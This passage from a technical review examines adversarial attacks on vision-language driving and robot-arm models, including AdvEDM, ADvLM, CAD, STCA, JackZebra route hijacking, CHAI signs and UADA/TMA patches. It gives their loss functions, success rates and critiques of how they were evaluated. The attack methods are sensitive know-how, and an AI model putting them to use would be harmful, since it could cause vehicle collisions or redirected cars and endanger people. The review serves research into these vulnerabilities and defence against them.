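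The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in each test, averaged over the models. The coarse baselines are PGD, MF-it and MF-ii.

| Test | AdvEDM-R | AdvEDM-A | Coarse baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image description, ASR | 76.8% | 70.2% | 73.9–85.2% |
| Image description, SPR | 66.7% | 71.6% | 11.3–19.2% |
| Dolphins benchmark, ASR | 74.5% | 71.5% | 14.8–17.3% |
| DriveLM-nuScenes, ASR | 80.8% | 76.3% | 14.3–19.5% |
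| Robot-arm planning, ASR | 68.8% | 64.5% | Below 20% |

The SPR row is better evidence of fine-grained control than the ASR row above it, because the coarse attacks remove nearly everything from a description. The SPR difference of about 50 percentage points is far too large for the quirks of the formula to explain. SS shows the same pattern, with 0.683 for AdvEDM-R and 0.726 for AdvEDM-A, against 0.287 to 0.368 for the baselines.

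Dolphins was the most vulnerable model in all four driving comparisons. AdvEDM-R succeeded against it in 84% and 86% of scenes, and AdvEDM-A in 79% and 82%. This may be because Dolphins has learned to answer in terms of driving, so it turns a changed perception into a definite maneuver more reliably than a general model does. The results give no sign that training on driving data protects a planner.

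The driving texts changed more than the image descriptions. SS was about 0.50 for AdvEDM-R and 0.52 to 0.53 for AdvEDM-A, roughly twice the baselines' values. *ADVEDM* attributes the higher scores to outputs that keep the form of a normal decision, such as an instruction to go straight or turn left. The scores are therefore better evidence of valid decisions than of preserved perception, because two sentences can have the same form but describe different streets.

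The robot-arm scores measure the models' decisions about photographs, not whether an arm completed its movements. To illustrate the attacks, the researchers also installed the models on a physical arm from Universal Robots, where the models' outputs controlled its movements.

### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers repeated the description test on 100 photographs, leaving out one loss at a time. Without L(global) or L(object), the success rate fell sharply, so changing only the summary or only the local patches is not enough. Without L(rest), the SPR fell to about 35% for AdvEDM-R and 40% for AdvEDM-A.

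Those last figures are still about twice the SPR of the best coarse baseline. Targeting one object therefore preserves part of the scene even when no term in the objective protects it, and L(rest) accounts for most of the remaining improvement.

They also varied the noise budget. At 4/255, the noise was too weak to change the model's perception reliably. From 12/255 upward, it began to disrupt the model's perception of the other objects, and the SPR dropped considerably. They settled on 8/255 as a compromise. A larger budget makes a coarse attack stronger, but past a certain point it makes a fine-grained one less effective.

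### Commercial models

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the planner's own encoders. To test the attacks without that access, the researchers computed the noise on four public encoders at once, three versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, and doubled the noise limit to 16/255. They then gave 100 altered MS-COCO photographs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

AdvEDM-R succeeded in 58% of cases with GPT-4o, 55% with Gemini and 60% with Claude, an average of 57.7%. The average SPR was 70.0%. The change of setting affected AdvEDM-A more, lowering its success rate by about 30 percentage points to roughly 40%.

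The SPR looks surprisingly high, because 16/255 is well into the range where noise seriously damaged other objects in the budget experiment. This is probably partly because 42% of the removals failed, and a failed removal often leaves the whole scene intact. Noise that has to work on four encoders is also less closely fitted to any one of them, so it may disturb an unfamiliar model less.

The three commercial models date from 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. The test also covered only image descriptions, so it shows that an unseen model can overlook an object but provides no evidence about such a model's driving or robot-arm decisions.

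### Is the comparison with coarse attacks fair?

In the decision tests, the fine-grained attacks succeed roughly four or five times as often as the coarse ones. Much of that gap arises because *ADVEDM* counts an attack as successful only if the model makes the decision expected after the chosen edit. This favors AdvEDM-R, which receives the name of the object to remove, over PGD, which was not designed to produce a particular decision.

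The comparison shows only that attacks aimed at one object produce the effect of changing that object much more often than attacks without such an aim. It doesn't show that coarse attacks cause four or five times fewer dangerous decisions, which would require counting every unsafe output, whatever its cause.

The driving results also lack a control with unaltered images. If the truck is some distance ahead, the model may answer "continue straight" with or without the truck, and such a trial could count as a success even if the noise did nothing. Some of the baselines' 14% to 20% may come from such coincidences. They can't explain most of the success of AdvEDM-R and AdvEDM-A, but they could inflate it somewhat.

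A coarse method with a better target would be a fairer comparison for AdvEDM-R than the three baselines in *ADVEDM*. An attacker could edit the truck out of the photograph and then move the whole image's embedding toward that of the edited version. This method uses the same knowledge as AdvEDM-R, and it would preserve much of the scene because the edited photograph shows the same street.

Nie and colleagues later tested older methods on a single-object task, in which the attack had to turn one concept in a photograph into another. An LLM gave 1 point for a complete substitution, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. MF-it and MF-ii averaged at most 0.13 on each of four models, both in captions and in answers to questions. M-Attack, a newer method that also aligns whole images but uses random crops and several encoders, averaged 0.450 in captions and 0.411 in answers. MF-it and MF-ii are therefore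 weak at this task, but their scores understate how well whole-image attacks can change a single object.

*RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) gives every targeted attack the same goal. Its benchmark has 832 multiple-choice questions about physical scenes, including driving and manipulation. For each question, an AI agent picks a plausible wrong answer and has an image model produce a picture in which that answer would be right, sometimes by editing the original image. Lou and colleagues wrote their own version of AdvEDM-A and tested it alongside eleven other methods on 13 newer VLMs, including Gemini 3 Flash and several Qwen3.5 models.

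AdvEDM-A lost its lead in this test. The models gave wrong answers in 42.7% of cases under AdvEDM-A, compared with 46.3% under M-Attack and 48.1% under FOA-Attack, which also pulls the image toward the target picture. Without any attack, they were wrong in 32.9% of cases, so AdvEDM-A added about ten percentage points. On Gemini 3 Flash it added only five. Blending the target picture into the original at 30% strength, with no optimization, produced wrong answers in 44.8% of cases, although a person would notice the blend.

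Lou and colleagues' reimplementation is the closest thing to an independent check on AdvEDM-A, but it differs from the original experiments in almost every respect. Lou and colleagues had no access to the victim models' encoders and used three CLIP models as surrogates, whereas *ADVEDM* used four encoders in its transfer test. They also arranged the losses differently, with one term to move the [CLS] embedding, one to preserve the other patches, and one to redistribute attention.

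Nearly half of the questions (401) test whether the model mistakes the state of something, for instance whether a task has succeeded. Another 159 concern positions or directions, and the rest involve actions, timing, attributes and, in 44 cases, the number of objects. Adding an object is poorly suited to making a model misjudge whether a gripper has closed, and a method that preserves the rest of the scene may also preserve the evidence for the correct answer.

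Lou and colleagues give a related explanation: attacks with tighter limits on what they may change transfer less well to unfamiliar models. This seems right, if incomplete, and it implies that precision makes black-box attacks less effective. Their result is compatible with the high success rates that *ADVEDM* reported for attacks with access to the planner's encoders. No one seems to have independently repeated those driving and robot-arm tests yet.

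### From presence to identity, position and relations

AdvEDM-R and AdvEDM-A change only whether the model perceives an object. *ADVEDM* acknowledges that an attacker could also change where an object appears to be or how it relates to others, and leaves both to future work. A driving model that perceives a pedestrian in the road as being on the sidewalk would make much the same mistake as one that misses the pedestrian. Its description would still include every object, so SPR would be 100% and would not reveal the attack.

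Later work has gone furthest with identity. To turn one thing into another, an attack has to suppress the original and install the replacement at the same time, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas AdvEDM-R and AdvEDM-A each do only one of these. V-Attack, the method of Nie and colleagues, does both with one loss. For every patch that matches the original concept, it raises

cos(vᵢ, target word) − cos(vᵢ, source word),

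where vᵢ is the patch's value feature, the less mixed vector from inside the last attention layer. The attack sums this over the matching patches and over several encoders.

V-Attack also selects its patches differently, using a threshold halfway between the highest and lowest similarity in the image. If the similarities with "dog" range from 0.10 to 0.28, every patch above 0.19 counts as part of the dog. The selection can then shrink or grow with the object, unlike a fixed 20%. Without this step, the score for answers to questions fell from 0.636 to 0.463 on the VLM DeepSeek-VL.

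To check that value features were responsible for the improvement, Nie and colleagues built an otherwise identical attack on ordinary patch embeddings, the kind AdvEDM relies on. It did worse on every model they tested. The experiment shows that patch embeddings are a less effective target, but it doesn't show how much V-Attack would outperform AdvEDM, which was not among the baselines.

Averaged over four models, V-Attack scored 0.567 in captions and 0.560 in answers, against 0.450 and 0.411 for M-Attack. It also worked on newer commercial models, with caption scores of 0.534 for GPT-5, 0.453 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.263 for Claude 4. Partial changes earn half a point, so these scores aren't success rates like those in *ADVEDM*. They also depend on the perturbation budget of 16/255. In a larger test on 1,000 ImageNet images, halving the budget lowered V-Attack's caption score on DeepSeek-VL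 from 0.421 to 0.292.

V-Attack has no term like L(rest). It relies on the value features being local enough that changing the dog won't affect the sofa. The published examples support this. GPT-4o described an apple beside a black office telephone, and a horse in a sandy landscape, with the surroundings apparently intact. But V-Attack's score measures only whether the substitution worked, while AdvEDM reports how much of the scene is preserved, so we can't tell which is more precise.

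The evidence on position and relations is limited. The closest is a set of 159 questions about positions and directions in Lou and colleagues' benchmark. In one of their examples, a model misjudges which way a gripper is moving. However, they report results by domain, such as driving or grasping, not by type of error. Their main score also counts any wrong answer as a success, so an attack meant to make a model confuse left with right could count as successful even if the model gave a different wrong answer.

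In a smaller check on 400 cases with Qwen3.5-9B, they did count how often the model chose the intended wrong answer. FOA-Attack raised that share by 19.1 percentage points compared with no attack. A whole-image method can evidently steer a model toward a specific mistake if the target picture shows that mistake. But the check combines all types of error, and a single multiple-choice answer doesn't show whether the model still perceives everything else correctly.

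## How do attacks on driving models change driving decisions?

Noise computed for one photograph and one prompt can fail against a driving model because people phrase the same instruction in different ways and the camera's view shifts as the car moves. It can also fail because many driving models reason in stages, from perception through prediction to planning, so a later stage may make up for an early mistake. Since late 2024, researchers have designed attacks to overcome these difficulties. The early ones make a driving model more likely to go wrong in some way, while a few newer ones let the attacker choose what the car does.

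### Noise that survives rewording and movement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced ADvLM in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They describe it as the first attack designed for driving VLMs. ADvLM is mainly a white-box attack and adds the same noise to every frame of a sequence.

Suppose the instruction is "turn left at the intersection". GPT-4V first writes alternatives such as "turn left ahead". ADvLM then keeps the versions with the lowest value of

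SE(tᵢ) + β · D(t, tᵢ),

where SE is the semantic entropy of the new version tᵢ, a measure of uncertainty about its meaning, and D is the distance between its word embedding and that of the original t. The aim is a set of prompts with one meaning and varied wording. With a positive β, however, the formula favors versions that stay close to the original wording, so either β is negative or the published formula has a sign error.

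Next, ADvLM picks "pivotal frames" using attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of a frame. It starts with the first frame and repeatedly adds the frame whose map is least similar to the average map of those already chosen. For a car approaching a crossing, this might give one frame where the model gives the most weight to the traffic light and another where it gives the most weight to a pedestrian.

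The attack then searches for the noise that minimizes

0.6 · L(image) + 0.4 · L(scene).

Both losses sum the negative log-probability of an undesirable answer, y*, over the reworded prompts. L(image) also varies the viewpoint, and L(scene) covers the pivotal frames. If y* has a probability of 0.5 under one prompt and 0.01 under another, those prompts add 0.69 and 4.61 to the loss. The attacker therefore reduces the loss most by improving the noise for the prompt under which y* is least likely.

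Choosing frames matters only for Dolphins, for which the attack used six frames. DriveLM's model and LMDrive, a VLM that drives in the CARLA simulator, take single images, so the attack used one frame for each.

On a score that combines language metrics with ratings by a GPT model, ADvLM lowered DriveLM from 56.55 to 39.58 and Dolphins from 42.63 to 32.99. Ordinary PGD lowered them to 42.49 and 33.60, so most of the damage doesn't depend on anything specific to ADvLM. The difference between the two attacks is clearer when each test case includes several wordings of the same question, as these DriveLM scores show.

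| Wordings per test case | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 42.49 | 39.58 |
| 3 | 56.79 | 49.14 | 44.78 |
| 5 | 57.16 | 55.49 | 50.54 |

Rewording weakens both attacks. With five wordings, PGD lowers the score by less than two points. ADvLM, which was designed to withstand rewording, still lowers it by 6.6 points, but that is well under half of its effect with one wording.

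In closed-loop tests with LMDrive, the score for collisions with other vehicles rose from 0.83 to 2.95 under ADvLM, compared with 1.45 under PGD. On one route, the simulated car veered into a gas station. These results are better evidence about driving than the text scores because the model's errors changed where the car went.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a real autonomous vehicle, built on a commercial chassis, with Dolphins making the decisions. They told it to go straight in ten runs with the noise and ten without. It left its route in seven of the attacked runs and in none of the others. It warned and braked within half a second in only two of those seven. The researchers added the noise digitally, directly to the model's input.

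ADvLM makes errors likely but does not control which wrong decision the model makes. Its formula includes a target answer, y*, but the tests count any drop in score or departure from the route as a success. The paper leaves targeted attacks to future work.

### Reasoning backward from a planning error

Cascading Adversarial Disruption (CAD), the black-box attack that Wang and colleagues published in January 2025, is designed to make an early error persist through the whole chain of reasoning. It starts at the end of the chain, with the mistake in the plan.

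For example, the planning error at a red light might be "the car drives through". An auxiliary model, GPT-4o, receives the images and writes a false prediction that would explain the error, such as "cross traffic will stay stopped". It then writes a false perception that would explain the prediction, such as "the light is green". CAD joins the statements into one text, ŷ, in which each statement supports the next.

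The first loss pulls the image toward this text. It is

1 − cos(E(x + δ), g(ŷ)),

where E and g are CLIP's image and text encoders, x is the original image and δ is the noise. This is the same kind of image-to-text matching as MF-it, which transferred poorly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. CAD's text at least describes a believable street, and the attack doesn't rely on this loss alone.

The second loss concerns the scene as a whole. CLIP compares the image with two phrases, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and CAD tries to reverse which one matches better. It converts the two similarities into probabilities with a softmax and raises the lower one. If the original image has a similarity of 0.26 with "safe" and 0.22 with "unsafe", the loss is effectively the difference, 0.04. If the noise changes the similarities to 0.22 and 0.27, the loss falls to −0.05 and "unsafe"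 becomes the better match.

CAD targets the opposite of a scene's original match, whether that was "safe" or "unsafe", even if the resulting mistake is the less dangerous one. Making a dangerous crossing match "safe" could lead a car to keep going, while making an empty road match "unsafe" could cause needless braking.

A third loss, the simplest coarse objective, pushes the image's embedding away from its original position. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a similar loss to compute camouflage that causes wrong driving commands.

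All three losses contribute to the attack. Removing the text loss weakened it by 19.66% on average, removing the safe-or-unsafe loss by 13.94%, and removing the third by 15.22%. The noise budget was 0.1 (about 26/255), the same as in ADvLM and more than three times the usual 8/255. A smaller budget of 0.02 (about 5/255) also had some effect, lowering Dolphins' score from 44.88 to 40.48 on a dataset that Wang and colleagues built with a slightly extended version of CAD.

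### What CAD changed in the tests

The table gives the overall scores on recorded driving scenes. AnyAttack, a general attack on VLMs, was the strongest of the older methods on average.

| Model | No attack | AnyAttack | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 44.88 | 38.42 | 34.67 |
| DriveLM | 53.55 | 48.62 | 46.32 |
| LLaVA | 45.50 | 39.09 | 36.90 |
| GPT-4o | 47.61 | 39.57 | 33.90 |

CAD clearly lowers the models' scores, but much of what those scores measure isn't driving decisions. The score for every model except DriveLM averages six tasks from the Dolphins benchmark (weather, traffic, time, scene, objects and detailed description), none of which is a planning task. ADvLM's results for Dolphins come from the same six tasks.

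A lower total score on DriveLM doesn't show that the model chose worse actions. The accuracy component was 70% both with and without the attack, and the component rated by ChatGPT fell by less than one point. Most of the decline in the total came from a matching score, which dropped from 38.31 to 19.58, and from two scores for written answers.

In a closed-loop test, Wang and colleagues had LMDrive follow routes in CARLA and attacked its camera images every 50 frames. The driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, fell about 19%, from 49.29 to 39.99. The best of the other attacks lowered it to 42.92. Route completion fell from 59.32% to 54.59%, which could be chance, since the unattacked figure had an uncertainty of ±6.69. In one example, the car turned left off a straight road and hit a fence.

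### The vehicles behind the 61.11% figure

The paper's abstract reports that attacks on real autonomous vehicles reduced route completion by 61.11%. The vehicles were JetBot and LIMO, two small wheeled research robots, driving on a hand-built track. Dolphins produced commands such as "Keep going straight", and the language model LLaMA converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles.

For this test, Wang and colleagues printed CAD's noise as adversarial patches and attached them to a stop sign and to a second LIMO, which served as an obstacle. Each robot drove three routes, three times with the patches and three times without. A run counted as successful if the robot completed the route without a collision.

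| Robot | Successful runs without patches | Successful runs with patches |
|---|---|---|
| JetBot | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| LIMO | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Both | 13 of 18 (72.22%) | 2 of 18 (11.11%) |

The 61.11% is a fall in percentage points, calculated as the difference between the last two percentages. It measures the share of successful runs, whereas CARLA's route completion measures how much of a route the car covers. Because the paper uses "route completion" for both measures, it can report a fall of 61 points on the track and 5 points in the simulator.

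Even with so few runs, a fall from 13 successes to 2 is unlikely to be chance. It is less clear how much of the fall the computed pattern caused, because the experiment only compared objects with a patch to objects without one, and an ordinary sticker might also make a stop sign harder to recognize. The robots also failed 5 of 18 runs without any attack. The experiment shows that a VLM can steer a small robot into an obstacle when patches are present, but it provides little evidence about full-size cars.

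In its tests, CAD also makes errors likely, but no particular error. Wang and colleagues treat the attack as untargeted and count any lower score or accident-prone behavior as a success. This is a little surprising, because the text ŷ describes a specific planning mistake, and they could have counted how often the model made it.

### Disrupting the movement in a video

A video also contains information that no single frame does. For example, a model may need several frames to work out whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road or back onto the sidewalk. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, October 2026) describes an attack called STCA that targets this information.

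STCA collects captions for the video from two VLMs. CLIP then selects the three captions that best fit the video and the 60 frames that best match those captions. An object detector then draws boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, and the attack adds noise only inside the boxes. This noise pushes each frame away from the captions in the embedding space of a surrogate model.

The second stage finds where the boxes change from one frame to the next. If the box around a pedestrian moves five pixels to the right, it uncovers a five-pixel strip on the left and covers a new one on the right. STCA adds more noise in these strips. It also uses a second surrogate to lower the cosine similarity between neighboring frames, so that the sequence no longer looks continuous to the model, and to weaken the match between the video and its captions.

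The table gives the ASR on 800 videos from BDD100K, a large dashcam dataset, and on 85 scenes from nuScenes. Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are general VLMs that accept video.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, first stage | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0% | 84.2% | 64.7% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 47.1% |

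The second stage makes the attack much stronger against the two general models but no stronger against Dolphins on BDD100K. Disrupted movement may not fully explain the gains, because the second stage also adds noise, uses a new surrogate and has its own caption loss. Bin Jahlan and colleagues varied the noise budget and the number of steps but did not test these parts separately.

An STCA attack counts as a success if the model's descriptions before and after the attack have a word overlap below 0.5. The overlap is the number of distinct words the two descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

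Word overlap between a model's descriptions before and after an attack doesn't measure whether the driving decision changed. "The light is red and the car should stop" and "The light is green and the car should go" share six of ten distinct words, an overlap of 0.6, so the attack counts as a failure even though the decision is the opposite. "The car slows for a pedestrian" and "The vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" share one of twelve, so the attack counts as a success even though the car does the same thing.

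A model may also word its answer differently each time, and the study doesn't compare two descriptions of the same unaltered video. FGSM, a simple one-step attack, had an attack success rate of 18.1% on Dolphins, 25.2% on Video-LLaVA and 35.4% on Qwen2.5-VL. These rates suggest a rough upper limit on the effect of wording differences alone. The full attack changes the general models' descriptions far more often.

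In the published example for Dolphins, the attack changed the model's description from a car that moves forward and then stops to a car that drives forward. The study didn't score driving decisions, so the attack success rate doesn't show how many other successes were like this one. STCA makes the model's description likely to change, but it doesn't select the new description or an action.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues conclude that training on driving data may make Dolphins more robust. Another explanation is that Dolphins describes most scenes in similar words, so the overlap stays high even when the meaning changes. Dolphins was the most vulnerable model in the driving tests of *ADVEDM*, which scored decisions and gave the attacker access to the model's encoders.

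### A new trajectory with the same explanation

Several attacks from 2026 target the car's trajectory directly. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) attacks Alpamayo, a driving VLA from NVIDIA. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), Alpamayo's VLM processes the camera images, the car's recent motion and a prompt, and writes a short text linking the driving decision to its causes. An action expert like π0's then uses the VLM's internal states to produce acceleration and curvature values.

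The text and the trajectory depend on the same internal states, but not on the same aspects of them. Feng and colleagues calculate the direction d in which a small change to the states most affects the trajectory, then remove the part that also affects the text:

d′ = normalize((I − P) d),

where P projects onto the directions that change the text. In two dimensions, if the text depends only on the first coordinate and d is (0.6, 0.8), removing the first coordinate and rescaling gives (0, 1). Alpamayo's d needs hardly any correction, since its overlap with the text directions averages only 1.87%. The attacker, who has full access to the model, computes image noise that moves the internal states along d′.

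Adding noise to all the camera images left the explanation word-for-word identical but produced a plan that led to a collision the original plan avoided in 52.6% of 154 scenes. With a digital patch in the forward camera's images, the rate was 35.1%. It was 4.55% for an attack on the trajectory that didn't try to preserve the text. Most of the improvement over that attack doesn't require d′. An attack that simply penalized changes to the text caused collisions at a similar rate and kept the explanation intact in 83.0% of cases, compared with 89.5% for the best version using d′.

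These are open-loop results. Feng and colleagues compared a 6.4-second planned path with the recorded positions of other traffic, so other drivers couldn't react and Alpamayo couldn't correct its plan a moment later.

The explanations were also rather vague before any attack. Across 1,181 clips, Alpamayo used only 258 different explanations. The most common one, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared with plans to move anywhere from 10 to 208 meters. An explanation that fits so many plans can easily stay the same when the plan changes.

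Still, a changed explanation is a useful warning under ordinary disturbances. When *Lost in Fog* (2026) exposed Alpamayo to conditions such as noise and fog, the trajectory deviated by 21.82 meters on average if the explanation changed and by 4.13 meters if it didn't. Feng and colleagues' attack removes this warning by searching for disturbances that leave the explanation unchanged.

Their attack is finer-grained than ADvLM or CAD because it changes the action while preserving the explanation. However, its objective rewards any large change in the trajectory rather than a specific maneuver, and the collisions result from those changes. *ReasonBreak* (2026) doesn't target a specific maneuver either, but it corrupts the text input, for example by scrambling words, to disturb the reasoning or the trajectory.

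### Choosing the command or the route

An attacker who wants a specific decision has to include it in the attack's objective. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) does this with readable signs. The attacker picks a target command, such as "proceed" where the right decision is to stop, and searches for a sign whose wording and appearance make the model output that command across several images of a scene.

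CHAI uses signs to make driving models choose the wrong action. Unlike adversarial noise, the signs contain a real message, which the model wrongly follows. The wording alone may not be enough to change the model's decision. In one example, a DriveLM system running on GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colors. CHAI's success rate on DriveLM reached 81.8%.

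Other attacks specify the type of movement. *Off the Rails* (2026) uses image noise to make planners switch to unsafe trajectories. These planners score a fixed set of possible trajectories and are not VLMs. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacks driving VLMs with a patch and counts the video frames in which it changes the output in the intended direction.

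*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the strongest control over a driving VLA so far. Its attack, JackZebra, makes a car follow the attacker's route instead of its own while still driving normally. The attacker drives ahead of the victim and shows adversarial patches on a screen on the back of their own car. Each patch is designed to steer the victim in one of five directions.

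To compute a patch δ, the attack solves

min over δ, max over c, of L(y*, f(x, δ, c)),

where y* is the desired output, such as waypoints that bear left, f is the driving model, x is the recorded scene and c stands for limited changes to the background and the navigation signals. The inner step looks for the conditions in which the patch works worst, and the outer step improves the patch for those conditions. During the drive, the attacker's car watches the victim through a rear camera and changes the patch when the victim strays from the chosen route.

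Sun and colleagues tested route hijacking in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, using SimLingo, a VLA built on a VLM of about one billion parameters. For each of 13 normal routes, they defined three alternatives that turned differently at one, two or three intersections. A hijack counted as successful only if the car reached the attacker's destination.

| Intersections | SimLingo hijacked |
|---|---|
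| 1 | 12 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 |

The total is 34 of 39, or 87%. The attack controlled individual movements less reliably. After a change of patch, SimLingo's steering shifted in the intended direction 73.3% of the time, while a car that ignored the patches might do so about half the time by chance. Unlike ADvLM and CAD, this attack lets the attacker see when a patch fails and correct the error with the next one, so the car can still reach the attacker's destination.

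This attack is fine-grained because the car still obeys traffic lights and stays on the road, but goes somewhere else. It is hard to carry out because the attacker has to stay in front of the victim and, for the patches computed on SimLingo itself, needs the model's weights. Sun and colleagues call the attack gray-box because the attacker can't see the victim's outputs or planned route during the drive.

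JackZebra had the same success rate, 34 of 39, against TCP, a much smaller driving model without a language model. This kind of hijacking therefore doesn't require a language model. The attack exploits a step that both models share, turning camera images into waypoints.

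## How do attacks make a robot arm fail at its task?

Researchers have designed attacks that make a robot arm fail by causing its model to output the wrong movements, misinterpret the scene or stop moving the arm. They test most of these attacks in simulation on LIBERO, which has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. In a typical task, the arm has to put a bowl on a plate within a fixed number of steps.

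A run counts as a failure whether the gripper closes on empty air, hovers over the table or knocks a bowl to the floor. A failure rate is therefore weak evidence of physical danger. It also needs a baseline, because OpenVLA fails about a quarter of the LIBERO tasks even without an attack.

### Attacks on the movements

An OpenVLA action has seven numbers: three set the gripper's displacement, three set its rotation, and one opens or closes it. The model chooses a bin for each number, and neighboring bins differ by about 0.007, so an attack that only makes the model choose a wrong bin may change the movement very little.

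*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* presents two untargeted patch attacks meant to cause larger deviations. For each number under attack, the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) finds the end of the range farthest from the correct value. It then minimizes

Σᵢ (sᵢ − fᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the far end and sᵢ is the average of all the bins, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. Suppose the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the far end is 1. If the model gives 0.3 a probability of 90% and 1 a probability of 10%, the average is 0.37 and the loss is 0.40. If the patch makes the two values equally likely, the average rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.12.

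The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) concerns only the displacement. It minimizes

α · cos(y′, y) + β / ‖y′ − y‖,

where y is the correct displacement, y′ is the displacement under attack, and α and β are weights. The cosine falls as the movement turns away from the correct direction, and the fraction falls as the two displacements grow further apart.

The paper also includes a Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), which makes a preset value more likely for one or more of the seven numbers. This value was always 0 in the tests, so when the targeted number is a displacement, the attack is meant to stop the gripper from moving along that axis.

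An attacker who can force a preset action can't necessarily make the arm perform a task of their choice. To put a bowl on a plate, the arm has to reach the bowl, descend, close the gripper, lift, move to the plate and let go. Each stage needs a different action, at a moment that depends on where the bowl is. A patch that produces the same value at every step can't generate this sequence. With a value of 0, it mostly prevents the arm from doing what the user asked, and the researchers observed a smaller range of motion along the attacked axis.

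The table shows average results for patches that target the three displacement numbers. The deviation is the difference between the actual and correct values, as a share of the largest possible difference.

| Patch | Deviation | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 11.4% | 99.5% |
| UPA | 14.5% | 89.7% |
| UADA | 17.9% | 100% |
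| TMA | Not reported | 100% |

An ordinary attack, which only lowers the probability of the correct bin, made almost every task fail. The risk that the model would just pick a neighboring bin therefore made little difference to the failure rate in this test. UADA's advantage was clearer with patches computed on recordings of real robots. UADA's patches made OpenVLA fail 100% of the simulated Object tasks, compared with 56.4% for the ordinary attack's patches.

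TMA also worked when it fixed only one of the seven numbers. The failure rate was at least 87% for six of them, but 67.6% for rotation about the x-axis. The paper suggests this is because many tasks don't need that rotation.

### How a small error grows

An average deviation of 11.4% can make the arm fail at almost every task because the model's errors affect the images it receives next, unlike errors on recorded photographs. If the model moves the arm slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the arm in the wrong place, and the model has to choose its next action from there.

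Suppose a patch adds an error of 2 millimeters at every step, always in the same direction. Let c be the share of the earlier error that remains after the model's next action. The gripper's distance from its proper path is then

eₜ₊₁ = c · eₜ + 2.

If the model corrects a fifth of the error at each step, c is 0.8 and the error levels off at 10 millimeters, which a gripper may tolerate. If it corrects nothing, the error reaches 40 millimeters after 20 steps. If the model's actions get worse as the gripper moves off course, and c is 1.1, the error reaches about 115 millimeters in the same 20 steps.

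Values of c above 1 are plausible because VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, which usually show the gripper on or near a successful path. The model therefore has less experience of returning to that path from far away. The robot can also run out of time while it tries to recover.

An attacker may be able to exploit this growth with a patch computed from only the beginning of a run. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker observe between 10 and 40 frames and then compute one patch, which stays the same for the rest of the run.

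The attack first finds the region that receives the most attention from the words of the instruction in the last observed frame. It places a patch of 42 by 42 pixels there and maximizes

Σₜ Σₙ dₙ,ₜ² + 12 · Σₜ cos(aₜ, u).

Here dₙ,ₜ is how far the patch moves the model's attention for noun n in frame t. If the instruction mentions a bowl, the patch should draw attention for "bowl" toward another part of the image. In the second sum, aₜ is the direction of the robot's movement under attack, and u is a direction that would make its path bend sharply. The attack chooses u from 100 random candidates.

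The new attack's patches, computed from 30 frames, made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 58.9% for UADA given the same frames. With only 10 frames, the new attack made it fail 58.7%. The attention and movement parts of the attack's objective both matter, since removing either one lowered the task failure rate on every suite at 30 frames.

In the first step after the patch appeared, the robot usually moved in a direction 30 to 60 degrees away from the one it took without the patch. Wang, Han and colleagues found that the robot often recovered from UPA's deviations but made repeated detours under their own patch. They attribute the lower failure rate on Spatial (73.8%, against 86.6% on Long) to short, constrained movements that let the robot correct small deviations. But the rate on Goal was about as low, at 72.8%, so task length can't be the whole explanation. The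 results are consistent with growing errors, but they are not direct measurements of that growth.

These failure rates also don't subtract failures that would have happened without an attack, and they are hard to compare with other studies. With 10 frames, UADA's failure rate on Long was 12.0%, but in two other papers OpenVLA failed 46% to 48% of these tasks without any attack. The study may have used only runs that succeed without the patch, since its second metric, which also counts delays, needs the completion time of an unattacked run.

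The attack is also slow. Computing a patch took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-center processor, while a run of 280 steps lasts about 47 seconds at OpenVLA's usual speed of about 6 steps per second. An attacker who started computing after the first 30 frames would usually finish after the run had ended, so the attack suits a robot that repeats the same task. The attack also uses the model's attention maps and predicted actions, which usually requires access to its weights.

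Wang, Han and colleagues also tried the attack on a physical arm, using an 18-centimeter printed patch on a stand. The success rate fell from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 trials. The drops are far too large to be due to chance, but the study reports no trials with a harmless printed square for comparison.

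### Attacks on the model's perception

Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) targets embeddings instead of movements, so an attacker needs access only to the model's encoders. UADA and UPA require access to the whole model, but in the same tests each made OpenVLA fail 97.4% of tasks on average, compared with 100% for EDPA. Access to the language model therefore seems to help an attacker little against OpenVLA.

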